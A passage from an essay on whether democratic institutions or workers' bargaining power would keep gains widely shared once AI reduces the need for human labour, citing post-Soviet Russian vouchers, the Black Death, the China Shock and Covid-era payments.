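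People may also sell what they receive. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how fast people may spend their capital, so that nobody can lose it for good. They would require the very rich, however, to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, much as American law requires of charitable foundations. They would also help small savers pool their money to get the returns that large investors get. But pooling gives a manager control of the money, so it spreads income better than power.

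### Robust institutions or bargaining power

If past reductions in inequality show that democratic institutions are good at repairing it, the same institutions can probably deal with AI. But if those reductions happened because employers, governments and armies needed ordinary people, AI could remove that need.

The second explanation fits several of the largest gains. English labourers became better off after the Black Death although Parliament tried to stop it. In Allen's account, British wages recovered once owners had to compete for workers. In the twentieth century, families spread wealth by saving from their pay. Institutions also don't reliably compensate people whose work loses its value. In *The China Shock* (2016), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American districts where Chinese imports had destroyed factory jobs. By their estimates, additional government payments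 replaced only about a tenth of the income that people lost, even though those people could vote in one of the world's richest countries.

But institutions have also outlasted the bargaining power that helped create them. Most Western countries ended conscription between the 1960s and the 2010s, and union membership has fallen in most of them since 1980. Yet average social spending in rich countries, much of which goes to pensioners, rose from about 15 percent of output in 1980 to about 20 percent recently. High taxes on top incomes were less durable, and the top federal income tax rate in the United States fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 37 percent by 2018.

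Governments can also act quickly when work stops. During the Covid pandemic, the United States sent payments to most households. The share of Americans in poverty, by a measure that counts government help, fell from nearly 12 percent in 2019 to 7.8 percent in 2021. Congress chose not to continue the payments, although the country had the money and the means to reduce poverty, and the share rose to 12.4 percent in 2022.

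None of these cases fully separates the effect of bargaining power from that of institutions, because every one of these societies still needed most of its people to work and pay taxes. If gains spread mainly because people had bargaining power, they need to secure taxes on capital or shares in it while employers still need their labor, because they may not be able to win these later. If institutions can keep spreading gains without that bargaining power, acting early risks some lost growth and some badly designed taxes, though a later government can change the taxes.
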